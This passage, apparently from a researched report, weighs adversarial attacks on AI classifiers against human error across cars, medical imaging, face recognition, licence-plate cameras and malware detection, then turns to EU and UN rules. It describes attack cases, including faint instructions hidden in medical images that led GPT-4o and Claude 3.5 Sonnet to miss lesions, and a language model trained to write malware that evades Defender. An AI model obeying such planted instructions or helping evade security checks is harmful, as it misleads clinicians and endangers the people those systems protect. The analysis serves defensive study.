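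According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (22 September 2026), Sara Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models. In one test, a pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of it look closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect, so a carmaker has reason to fix the problem even if it expects no attacks.

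The team used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site. The university's announcement doesn't give success rates or say whether the team attacked a production car's own braking system. The researchers also developed defences, including a change that helps conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. They are due to present the study in November.

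The announcement calls the vulnerability "previously overlooked", which is only partly right. *DepthVanish* (2025) cites earlier attacks that exploited the same ambiguity by spreading repeated noise over the whole image. In its test, simply repeating a pattern within a small patch had little effect, with an estimated distance of 7.1 metres against a true distance of 7. The Florida team says a small pattern can be enough if its position is right, so success probably depends on details of the pattern and the system.

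Other stereo attacks can make a car miss an obstacle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested camouflage on objects in simulation and with real stereo cameras. When run through a complete set of driving software, the attack caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning. Attacking one camera can be enough, since the software needs both views to calculate a distance. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, found that interfering with one lens of a commercial stereo camera shifted its distance estimates even though the other lens was clean.

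Radar and lidar measure distance from reflected radio waves or laser light rather than by matching two pictures, so either could expose the error. But the carmaker still has to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects something close, an attacker gains little by hiding an obstacle from the cameras, but can make the car brake for a false obstacle by fooling only the cameras. If it brakes only when the cameras and a second sensor agree, fooling the cameras is enough to hide a real obstacle but not to create a false one.

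### Who would alter a medical image

The tiny changes used in laboratory tests are much more practical against medical images than against road signs, because someone who alters a medical image can edit the file directly, while an altered sign has to fool a moving camera in changing light. The person with access to the file may also stand to gain from the misclassification.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes who might have a motive to attack medical systems, and members of the team developed the argument in *Science* in 2019. Payments to American hospitals and doctors depend on the diagnoses they record, and some already exaggerate them. The paper cites an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. If insurers began to require a program to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, a dishonest clinic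 could alter images to get that confirmation. An insurer could gain by altering images to make an ill patient look healthy, then refusing to pay for treatment.

If regulators accepted a program's reading of scans as evidence that a drug works, drug companies would have a motive to manipulate the readings. A company that made the readings in a clinical trial look slightly better might get an ineffective drug approved. In one study, the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval.

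Finlayson and colleagues explain why a fraudster might alter a patient's image rather than send a picture of somebody else's tumour. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether a new image matches the patient's earlier ones, or whether the same tumour has appeared in another claim. An altered picture of the right patient would pass both checks. But a doctor could still exaggerate a diagnosis without touching the image, as some do now, so the attack is attractive mainly where a program's output determines the payment.

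To test whether such attacks were feasible, Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on public data, one each to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma, a skin cancer. They report that both white-box and black-box attacks were highly successful on all three, but they did not test any hospital's own system. They used the same standard network design for all three because most successful medical classifiers of that period adapted one of a few ImageNet models. This similarity makes it easier to transfer an attack from one classifier to another.

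They also expected weaknesses to last. In 2013, most American hospitals still used disease codes from 1978, although a revision had existed since 1990. A hospital that updates its software this slowly can't correct all its systems in eight weeks, as Waymo did with its fleet.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Jan Clusmann and colleagues tested four general-purpose models that doctors might consult, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made 594 attempts to mislead the models with instructions placed in or alongside medical images. All four were susceptible and could fail to report a visible lesion. The attack resembles the misleading road signs, except that some of the instructions were too faint for a person to notice easily. The experiments took place outside any hospital, so they don't show how often an attack would affect a patient.

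### Whether a clinician would notice

A doctor who checks a program's answer can catch an attack by noticing that someone has altered the image, or by reaching the right diagnosis independently. Even specialists who are looking for alterations often miss them. In a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, Qianwei Zhou, Shandong Wu and colleagues used an image-generating model to change the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The changes reversed a program's answer on 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Five breast radiologists who tried to pick out the altered images found between 29% and 71% of them, and in a normal clinic they would not have been told to look.

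An independent diagnosis would be a better safeguard, because a change that misleads only the program leaves the evidence of disease visible to the doctor. The difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement should contradict it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in a 2023 study in *Radiology*, asking 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists thought an AI program had suggested, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

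| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the program's suggestion was wrong. The experiment used no altered images, but an attacked program's wrong answer would look to the radiologist much like any other wrong answer. These results probably overstate the danger to patients, since choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer, and people may take more care with real patients. They still show that a hospital can't assume a doctor who sees the program's answer first will judge the image independently.

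A hospital could have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the program's, though this would take up some of the time the program was meant to save. It would be especially useful for borderline images, which Finlayson and colleagues expect a careful fraudster to choose because specialists already disagree about them and a wrong answer would arouse little suspicion. But under the MASAI trial's arrangement, a falsely low score removes the second reader, and recording a diagnosis first would not bring that reader back.

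## Misclassification in security systems

A security classifier often has no further check on its decisions, so a door opens or a malicious file runs as soon as it gives the wrong answer. By contrast, a radiologist can overrule a program that misreads a mammogram, and an emergency brake can stop a car whose software has misread a sign. Each error in a security system also benefits an attacker, who can try again unless caught.

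An attacker chooses which error to cause. A fugitive walking past a police camera wants the system to miss him (evasion), while a thief at a staff entrance wants it to mistake him for an employee (impersonation). Face-recognition systems score how similar two faces are and report a match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, so an operator can't protect against both by adjusting it.

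### How accurate face recognition is

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The specialists had up to three months. The score in the table is the chance that a person or program rates a pair showing one person as more alike than a pair showing two people. Guessing would give 0.5.

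| Who or what made the comparison | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners (57) | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do quicker checks (30) | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with unusual natural ability (13) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners (53) | 0.76 |
| Students (31) | 0.68 |
| Best program of 2015 in the study | 0.68 |
| Best program of 2017 in the study | 0.96 |

In two years the programs went from the level of students to slightly above the typical examiner, though some examiners still did better and the test had only 20 pairs. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best program's gave a median score of 1.0, higher than combining two examiners' ratings gave, so the examiners and the program must have made different mistakes.

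These results are now out of date. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, tests face recognition programs by searching for people in a database of about 12 million. The best programs failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014, 0.2% in 2018 and about 0.1% by 2025. NIST also tests whether programs can tell if two photographs show the same person. When the threshold is set so that programs wrongly match only one in a million pairs of different people, the best programs wrongly reject fewer than 1% of pairs that show the same person. Most of the photographs in these tests are of good quality, and their subjects were not trying to fool the programs.

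### What a small error rate does to a large crowd

Suppose a system makes one false match per 10,000 comparisons, and a city's cameras compare a million people a day with a photograph of one wanted man:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 false alerts a day

Even if the man walks past every day and the system never misses him, 100 of each day's 101 alerts will be false. With 10,000 wanted people on the list, the same system would wrongly match about 63% of passers-by to at least one of them.

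A face recognition system that searches a long list needs a much lower false-match rate per comparison than one that searches a short list, because it compares each face with everyone on the list. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live face recognition system that London's police use. With a list of 10,000 people, the system raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, or one per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a million passers-by would cause about 170 false alerts. The system also missed 11% of the listed people who walked past, even though they were not trying to hide.

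Error rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST reported in 2019 that many face recognition programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. If a fifth of passers-by belonged to a group with ten times everyone else's false match rate, that group would account for about 71% of the false alerts. An impostor from that group would also be more likely to pass as someone else.

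In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. A face-recognition program had wrongly matched a blurry picture of a shoplifter to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face-recognition result alone.

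Nobody had attacked the program. A search through millions of photographs will usually find someone who looks like the thief, even if the thief is not in the database. Whoever checks the result then has to reject a lookalike, which is harder than rejecting a random stranger. This weakens the safeguard that the study by Phillips and colleagues seems to offer, because their examiners judged pairs independently of the program.

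### Impersonation and evasion outside the laboratory

Patterned glasses might fool an office camera that uses face recognition. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 paper by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, tested such glasses on a face-recognition network, which identified one man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich about 88% of the time. But the researchers had full access to the network, and Apruzzese and colleagues later found no reported incident that they could trace to this kind of attack.

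The successful impersonations on record used cruder methods. Chinese prosecutors said in 2021 that two people had used moving images made from bought photographs to pass a tax office's face checks, and had issued false invoices worth 500 million yuan, about $76 million. In a *Forbes* test in 2018, a 3D-printed copy of a reporter's head unlocked four Android phones but not an iPhone, which also measures depth. In both cases the software arguably identified the face correctly but failed to detect that it was not a live face, so more accurate face matching would not have helped.

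A surgical mask can be an easier way to evade face recognition than a printed pattern, because it costs almost nothing and doesn't have to be designed for a particular model. In 2020, NIST drew masks on photographs and tested programs written before the pandemic. The best programs failed to match about 0.3% of pairs of photographs of the same person without masks, and about 5% when masks were added. Many otherwise good programs failed on 20% to 50% of the masked pairs. Developers have since improved their programs on masked faces.

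Several designers now sell clothing that is supposed to confuse cameras. An early research version was a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from person-detecting software 52% to 63% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems’ blind spots*. A camera captures a passer-by many times, so a shirt that works most of the time may still fail to hide its wearer for the length of a street.

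Tests of adversarial clothing have often been inadequate. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticised researchers for making broad claims about security systems from limited physical trials, and warned that people who rely on these designs may face serious danger if the designs fail. Reviewers quoted in VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) complained that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height, weight or way of wearing the garment. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that most such clothing is "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them.

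### The car that a Flock camera missed

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and check their number plates against police lists. It has sold more than 120,000 of them to about 6,000 American police departments, according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026). On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove past one in a 2009 Toyota Yaris that he and the YouTube channel Donut Media had wrapped in a computer-generated pattern. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing, according to Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026). The pattern covers the bodywork but not the number plate, which is illegal to obscure.

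"We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, in remarks that TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* repeats. He claims to have beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that he ran 31.7 million tests, all digital. He told the magazine that beating any single model was "a solved problem" for him and that he was now looking for one pattern that beats many. He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them, which also makes his claims hard for anyone else to check.

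A video from Donut Media gives a less favourable picture. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* (2026) describes three stages of testing on the Yaris:

| Condition of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with the camera over 90% confident that it saw a vehicle |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected, at times as if the pattern had no effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Not detected |

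Swearingen says the camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%. If he is right, the pattern had to reduce that confidence by more than 15 points. It did so only once the wrap also covered the side windows, which makes the car dangerous to drive. According to Carscoops, the cameras also respond to details such as wheels and heat, and Swearingen had said that the wheels were a problem.

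Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* calls the Def Con drive "a single test". An attack that works only one time in 20 can still succeed on its first try, so one success can't show that the wrap works even a tenth of the time. The trials also involved one small car and don't show how the wrap would perform on other roads, in other weather or at night.

None of these accounts includes a response from Flock to the demonstration. At some point that month, according to Mother Jones, its press office was sending journalists an automatic reply that the media team was "touching grass and taking a break". An outside laboratory could determine how well the wrap works, but IPVM, which tests security cameras, says Flock repeatedly refused to sell it cameras, even at full price. A Flock spokesperson had criticised IPVM for testing indoors. IPVM called the criticism false and says Flock retracted it.

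A hacker group stole a Flock camera that had photographed about 50,200 vehicles in three weeks and produced almost 1.6 million images, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*. That is about 32 images per vehicle, so a car wrap pattern meant to evade the camera probably has to work from many slightly different angles. The same camera once mistook a motorcyclist's flag patch for a number plate. Flock could lower its confidence threshold to catch wrapped cars, but this would probably cause more errors of this kind.

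As the realistic-attacker view predicts, most people who want to defeat these cameras use simpler methods. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Minnesota who uses a roof rake to hold a sign in front of one. Others have sprayed paint on the lenses. Blocking a camera hides every car that passes it but leaves other cameras working. A reliable wrap would hide a car from all the cameras on its route, but would also make it very easy for a police officer to spot. A criminal who would rather be taken for someone else can use a copied number plate, which the camera will read correctly.

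Flock's cameras also wrongly flag drivers who aren't trying to evade them. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that the cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. Even a low error rate can produce a high share of false alerts when few cars are stolen. If one passing car in 10,000 were stolen and the cameras caught them all, they would reach that 32% if they wrongly flagged just one in 21,000 of the other cars.

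Some false alerts come from the rules around the classifier. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a driver whose plate, 34 10 DTM, matched a search for 34 DTM. Flock replied that the software had found the characters in the search. In San Diego, Hugo Parra spent nearly a month in jail after police linked his friend's car to an attempted carjacking. SoylentNews' *Cop seemingly ignored Flock camera timestamp to justify arrests* reports his lawyer's claim that Flock's record placed the car five miles away at the time. The city has denied the men's claims, and a lawsuit is due to follow. If the lawyer is right, police misread a camera record that could have cleared Parra.

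### Malware that changes until it passes

Learned malware detectors examine a file and estimate whether it is harmful, often before it runs. In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that one kind of alteration made CylancePROTECT, a well-known detector of this type, accept many unrelated malicious programs. The alteration worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. BlackBerry, which had recently bought Cylance, disputed that the bypass was universal, said it affected one component of the product, and released a fix within days.

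This is close to what Schneier calls a class break. Anyone could buy the product and practise on it privately. A customer's other defences might still have caught the files when they ran.

The results were similar in a public contest the same year, in which several teams attacked at once. The winner got all 50 malicious files past all three learned detectors, and the files still worked. Those detectors examined only a file's contents, so the contest doesn't show how complete commercial products would have performed.

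Malware detectors also lose accuracy even when nobody targets them, because malware writers keep changing their programs. Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues showed in *TESSERACT* (2019) that many published results for Android malware were too good because researchers had trained detectors on some files that were newer than the test files. Detectors trained only on older files and tested on later ones performed worse over the following months, so a detector's clean accuracy partly reflects how well it recognises older malware.

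More recent work shows both attacks and defenses improving. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested attacks on a classifier that Gmail uses to identify a file's type so that the right scanner can examine it. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the classifier 90% of the time. After the researchers strengthened it, an attacker who could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google put the stronger version into use. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five such files still has about a 67% chance that at least one will fool the stronger version.

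In 2025 the security firm Outflank reported training a language model to write programs that evade Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint. The training took about three months and cost about $1,500, and the programs evaded Defender roughly 8% of the time. The firm tested its own work against one product, and Microsoft can respond to the programs it sees.

### Guards, officers and analysts

Security staff also make many mistakes. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and those with more experience did no better. In 2015, undercover testers in the United States got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

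Disguises work on people as well. In 2010 a young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver in a silicone mask that made him look elderly, and the crew found out only when he took it off mid-flight. Fraudsters impersonated the French minister Jean-Yves Le Drian on the telephone and, using a similar mask, on video calls, and took more than €50 million from wealthy victims. A program that compared the masked faces with photographs of the real people might have done better than the victims.

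If attempts are independent, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of success follows from the same formula as for finding a classifier's mistakes:

| Barrier | Success per try | Tries for a 95% chance | Likely cost of a failed try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport officers in the 2014 test | 14% | 20 | Arrest |
| Airport screeners in the 2015 test | 96% | 1 | Arrest |
| Defender, against Outflank's programs | 8% | 36 | A little computing time |

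The malware detector has the lowest error rate in the table but may still be the easiest to beat repeatedly. An impostor who faces arrest after one failure has only a 14% chance of getting past a passport officer, whereas a malware writer can make all 36 attempts against the detector in an afternoon on his own copy of it. There is therefore good evidence that attempts differ in risk and effort, but the difference depends on whether the attacker has to turn up in person. An intruder at a guarded turnstile risks arrest whether a camera or an officer checks his face, while a fraudster can phone or email thousands of people at little risk.

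The evidence on speed is also fairly clear. Swearingen's 31.7 million tests amount to about one a second for a year. A person testing one pattern every six seconds without sleeping would need about six years. But he ran these tests on open-source detectors, and his result on a real Flock camera was much less convincing.

It is harder to assess whether machines are more likely than people to all make the same mistake. The Cylance case shows that one discovery can work for many files and against every customer with the same version, and no comparable trick is known that makes every passport officer accept the same impostor. But people can also fail together when their organisations have them rely on the same source. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 organisations installed it. Their analysts worked separately,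 but nearly all of them trusted the update, and months passed before the security company FireEye discovered the attack. Nobody has published a test of one wrapped car against many Flock cameras, so it is unknown whether the cameras share a weakness.

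## Weighing accuracy against attack, and what regulators require

Two systems with the same weakness can face very different numbers of attacks, because some attackers can keep trying at less risk than others. A malware writer, for example, risks little by trying again compared with an impostor at passport control. An operator choosing between a program and a person has to combine the frequency of attacks, their success rate and the harm from each error.

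### Expected loss

The attack share, p, is the fraction of a system's inputs that come from an attacker. Let e be the system's error rate on ordinary inputs and a its error rate on attacked ones. Let C be the cost of an ordinary error and K the cost of an attacked one. The expected loss per input is

(1 − p) × e × C + p × a × K

Ordinary tests estimate e, and adversarial tests estimate a. No test set can provide p or K, because they depend on who wants the system to fail and what that person would gain.

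Suppose system 1 is more accurate on ordinary inputs and system 2 resists attack better. Write k for K/C, the number of times more an attacked error costs. The two systems have the same expected loss when

p = (e₂ − e₁) / [(e₂ − e₁) + k × (a₁ − a₂)]

Below this break-even share the operator should choose system 1, and above it system 2.

The first example is a choice between two CIFAR-10 classifiers from Bunzel's comparison. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, while the most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Assume that an attacker always fools the ordinary model, and that all errors cost the same. The defended model gives up 5.9 percentage points on ordinary pictures and gains 75.28 on attacked ones:

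0.059 / (0.059 + 0.7528) ≈ 7.3%

The defence is worth having only if attackers supply more than about 7% of the pictures. That threshold depends on which ordinary model the operator could use instead. Bunzel reports 95.34% accuracy on clean pictures for an ordinary network of roughly similar design to the defended one. The defended network is only 1.7 points less accurate than that, so the threshold falls to about 2.3%.

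Now replace the defended model with a person who gets 6% of pictures wrong, attacked or not. This figure is illustrative, not a measurement. The ordinary model leads by 5.5 points on ordinary pictures and trails by 94 on attacked ones:

0.055 / (0.055 + 0.94) ≈ 5.5%

| Attack share | Ordinary model, errors per 1,000 pictures | Defended model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 64 | 60 |
| 1% | 15 | 66 | 60 |
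| 5% | 55 | 73 | 60 |
| 10% | 105 | 82 | 60 |
| 20% | 204 | 101 | 60 |

The ordinary model makes the fewest errors below 5.5%, and the person makes the fewest above it. The defended model never does best, but an operator might still choose it if people were too slow or too expensive for the job.

The person's resistance to attack matters little here. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would get about 9.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, and including those errors raises the break-even share only from 5.5% to 5.7%. The person's ordinary error rate matters much more. When an attack always fools the program and never affects the person, the break-even share is almost exactly the program's lead in percentage points. The winning network in the German traffic-sign test led the average participant by 0.62 points and the best individual by 0.24. If attackers could always fool the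 network, it would lose its advantage over the average participant once they supplied about 0.62% of the signs, and over the best individual at about 0.24%.

A small share of attacks can therefore erase a large relative lead. In the example, the program makes a twelfth as many errors as the person. If both made a tenth as many errors as they do now, that ratio would stay the same, but the attack share needed to erase the program's lead would fall from 5.5% to 0.55%.

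### When an attacked error costs more

The errors that an attacker chooses to cause usually do more harm than accidental ones. A face-recognition turnstile that wrongly rejects an employee wastes a minute of her time, whereas one that admits a thief may cost the company several laptops. If an attacked error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the ordinary model's advantage over the person disappears at

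0.055 / (0.055 + 100 × 0.94) ≈ 0.06%

A program that classifies 100,000 pictures a year would lose its advantage if attackers supplied 59 of them, or about one in 1,700. If all errors were equally harmful, attackers would have to supply about 5,500.

These figures hold only if every attack succeeds. The table shows the break-even share between the ordinary model and the person when some attacks fail.

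| Attacked inputs the model gets wrong | All errors cost the same | Attacked errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 58% | 1.4% |

The tests on four production cars, where published attacks worked in 6.67% of cases, suggest that the bottom row may be more accurate for some physical attacks. The top row applies to an attacker who repeats a single known mistake. The defended model would also get 100% of that attacker's inputs wrong, so the ordinary model is better in this case at any attack share below 100%.

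Expected loss is the same whether 1,000 errors happen on one day or over ten years, and people who judge systems by the worst case will object to that. An operator who could cope with the errors only if they were spread out can allow for this by setting K higher. The uncertainty in K, p and a is a harder problem, because an error in any of them can change the result a lot.

### The 2018 calculation and the broken defence

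Goodfellow made a similar calculation in his 2018 lecture, using ImageNet and treating all errors as equally bad. He compared an undefended network with one that had ordinary adversarial training and one that used a newer method, adversarial logit pairing. The logit-pairing network would be preferable to the undefended one only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of the inputs. The network with ordinary adversarial training was more accurate on clean pictures than the logit-pairing network, but at every attack share one of the other two made fewer errors.

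Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Goodfellow had introduced the newer method earlier that year in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, the developer shows the network a picture and an attacked copy, and penalises it if the two sets of logits differ. A second penalty, for wrong answers on the original, is meant to preserve clean accuracy. The three researchers claimed the best results yet on ImageNet. They reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks of up to 16/255 that aimed for a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for the earlier form of adversarial training.

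Two months after the lecture, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the developers' released models. The developers' test code limited attacks to 20 steps. Raising the limit to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and an attack of up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6% and produced the targeted wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the network classified only 0.1% of the pictures correctly.

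Engstrom and colleagues also mapped how the network's error changed as they altered a picture. Logit pairing sometimes made the error change less smoothly near the original picture, so an attack that follows the gradient needed more steps to find a mistake, but the mistakes were still within the limit on how much the picture could be altered. The developers accepted the result for the released models, but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models.

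Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) reached a slightly more favorable conclusion in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They found that adversarial logit pairing might provide some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed. Two faster methods that its developers proposed in the same paper only made attacks harder to compute.

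The effect on the break-even share is large. Goodfellow's text gives only the 7.1%, so the accuracies behind it have to be inferred. If the defence's lead under attack was the published 27.9 points, a break-even share of 7.1% implies that it cost about 2.1 points of clean accuracy. With a lead of only 0.6 points, the same cost gives

2.1 / (2.1 + 0.6) ≈ 78%

An operator who had installed the released model because he expected 10% of his inputs to be attacks would have given up accuracy and gained almost no protection against attacks. Goodfellow had warned in the lecture that a better attack could lower either model's accuracy and change the trade-off.

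The 75.28% accuracy under attack in the CIFAR-10 example is also an upper bound. If a better attack cut it to 50%, the break-even attack share would rise from 7.3% to 10.6%. A collapse like that of logit pairing is less likely, because researchers designed AutoAttack to catch defences that merely obstruct gradients. An operator should still treat 7.3% as the lowest attack share at which this defence could break even.

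### Why the attack share is not fixed

The calculations so far assume that attackers are equally active whichever system the operator chooses. Goodfellow noted that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks. To see how this could work, suppose an attempt costs $5. It pays an attacker if his gain, multiplied by the chance of success, is more than that:

| System | Attacked inputs it gets wrong | Smallest gain worth an attempt |
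|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100% | $5 |
| Defended model | 24.72% | $20 |
| Person | 6% | $83 |

The defended model deters anyone who would gain between $5 and $20, which could remove most of the attacks on an operator who faces many small frauds. But even if it deterred every attacker, it would still misclassify 6.4% of ordinary pictures, and the ordinary model would be the better choice unless attackers supplied more than 5.9% of its inputs.

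When an attacker stands to gain more, the defence may only slow him down. If he can keep trying until he succeeds, and his attempts are independent, he needs one attempt against the ordinary model and about four against the defended one. He succeeds once in either case, so the harm from attacks is the same, but the defended model has a higher attack share and is less accurate on ordinary inputs. The defence then helps only if four attempts cost the attacker too much or give somebody time to notice him.

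High accuracy can raise the attack share, because more people rely on an accurate system, which makes it a more valuable target. The share measured in a small trial may therefore be far lower than the finished product's, and it can jump when somebody publishes an attack method. Suppose a program receives the same number of inputs each day and faces no attacks for 51 weeks. Then a method appears online, and attackers supply 10% of the inputs for a week. The average for the year is about 0.19%, more than three times the 0.06% that the program can tolerate when an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

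If the operator noticed within a day and handed the work back to people, the average would be only 0.03%, and the program would still have been the better choice over the year. The benefit of a more accurate program can therefore depend on how quickly someone detects an attack and whether anyone is still available to take over. A regulator can ask for fast detection and backup staff without having to predict the attack share.

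### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both ordinary errors and attacks. It places extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and programs that identify people by their faces at a distance. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, which the article names.

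The article uses "robustness" differently from most researchers. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. This matters in practice because the paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness doesn't mention cybersecurity. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and argue that legal terms should match machine-learning research more closely.

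Article 15 sets no minimum for accuracy or for resistance to attack. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested, but it doesn't specify which attack to use in the test. A buyer could therefore receive a reassuring figure from a weak test, such as the 27.9% for logit pairing.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote face recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation gives late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

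Some systems will escape the duties for longer. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage suppliers from fixing weaknesses, because redesigning an old classifier to resist attack might subject them to all of the Act's duties. Much could therefore depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

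Suppliers may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. A system that satisfies that law counts as meeting those requirements to the extent that the supplier's declaration of conformity covers them. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

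Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to cars and certain other products, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The European Union expects corresponding requirements to be added to the separate laws for these products "in due course". Until then, a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15 to protect its sign recognition against adversarial examples.

### The careful human driver

International rules for automated driving are further along. In June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules, because countries belong to two different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect through national law. UN Regulation No. 185 will let countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but it is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after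 six months unless more than a fifth of them object. An official of the responsible working party expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News (2026) estimated roughly one month, which was too early for this regulation.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central requirement in the January draft is that an automated car be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than the comparison with average drivers in Waymo's crash statistics. Waymo's cars might well meet it, but being safer than the average driver wouldn't prove that they do.

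Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, explains that manufacturers have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough to sell. The rules don't express the level of a careful driver as a crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal for interpreting the standard. Manufacturers would explain how they determined and applied the level of a careful driver, taking account of national differences. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or define how a careful driver behaves.

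The choice of method could decide how the standard treats attacks. If a manufacturer compares only overall crash rates, a few doctored signs will hardly affect the result. If it compares behaviour in each situation, a car that drives past a stickered stop sign fails, because a careful driver would have stopped. The second method resembles the "human-robust" test that the Go researchers proposed.

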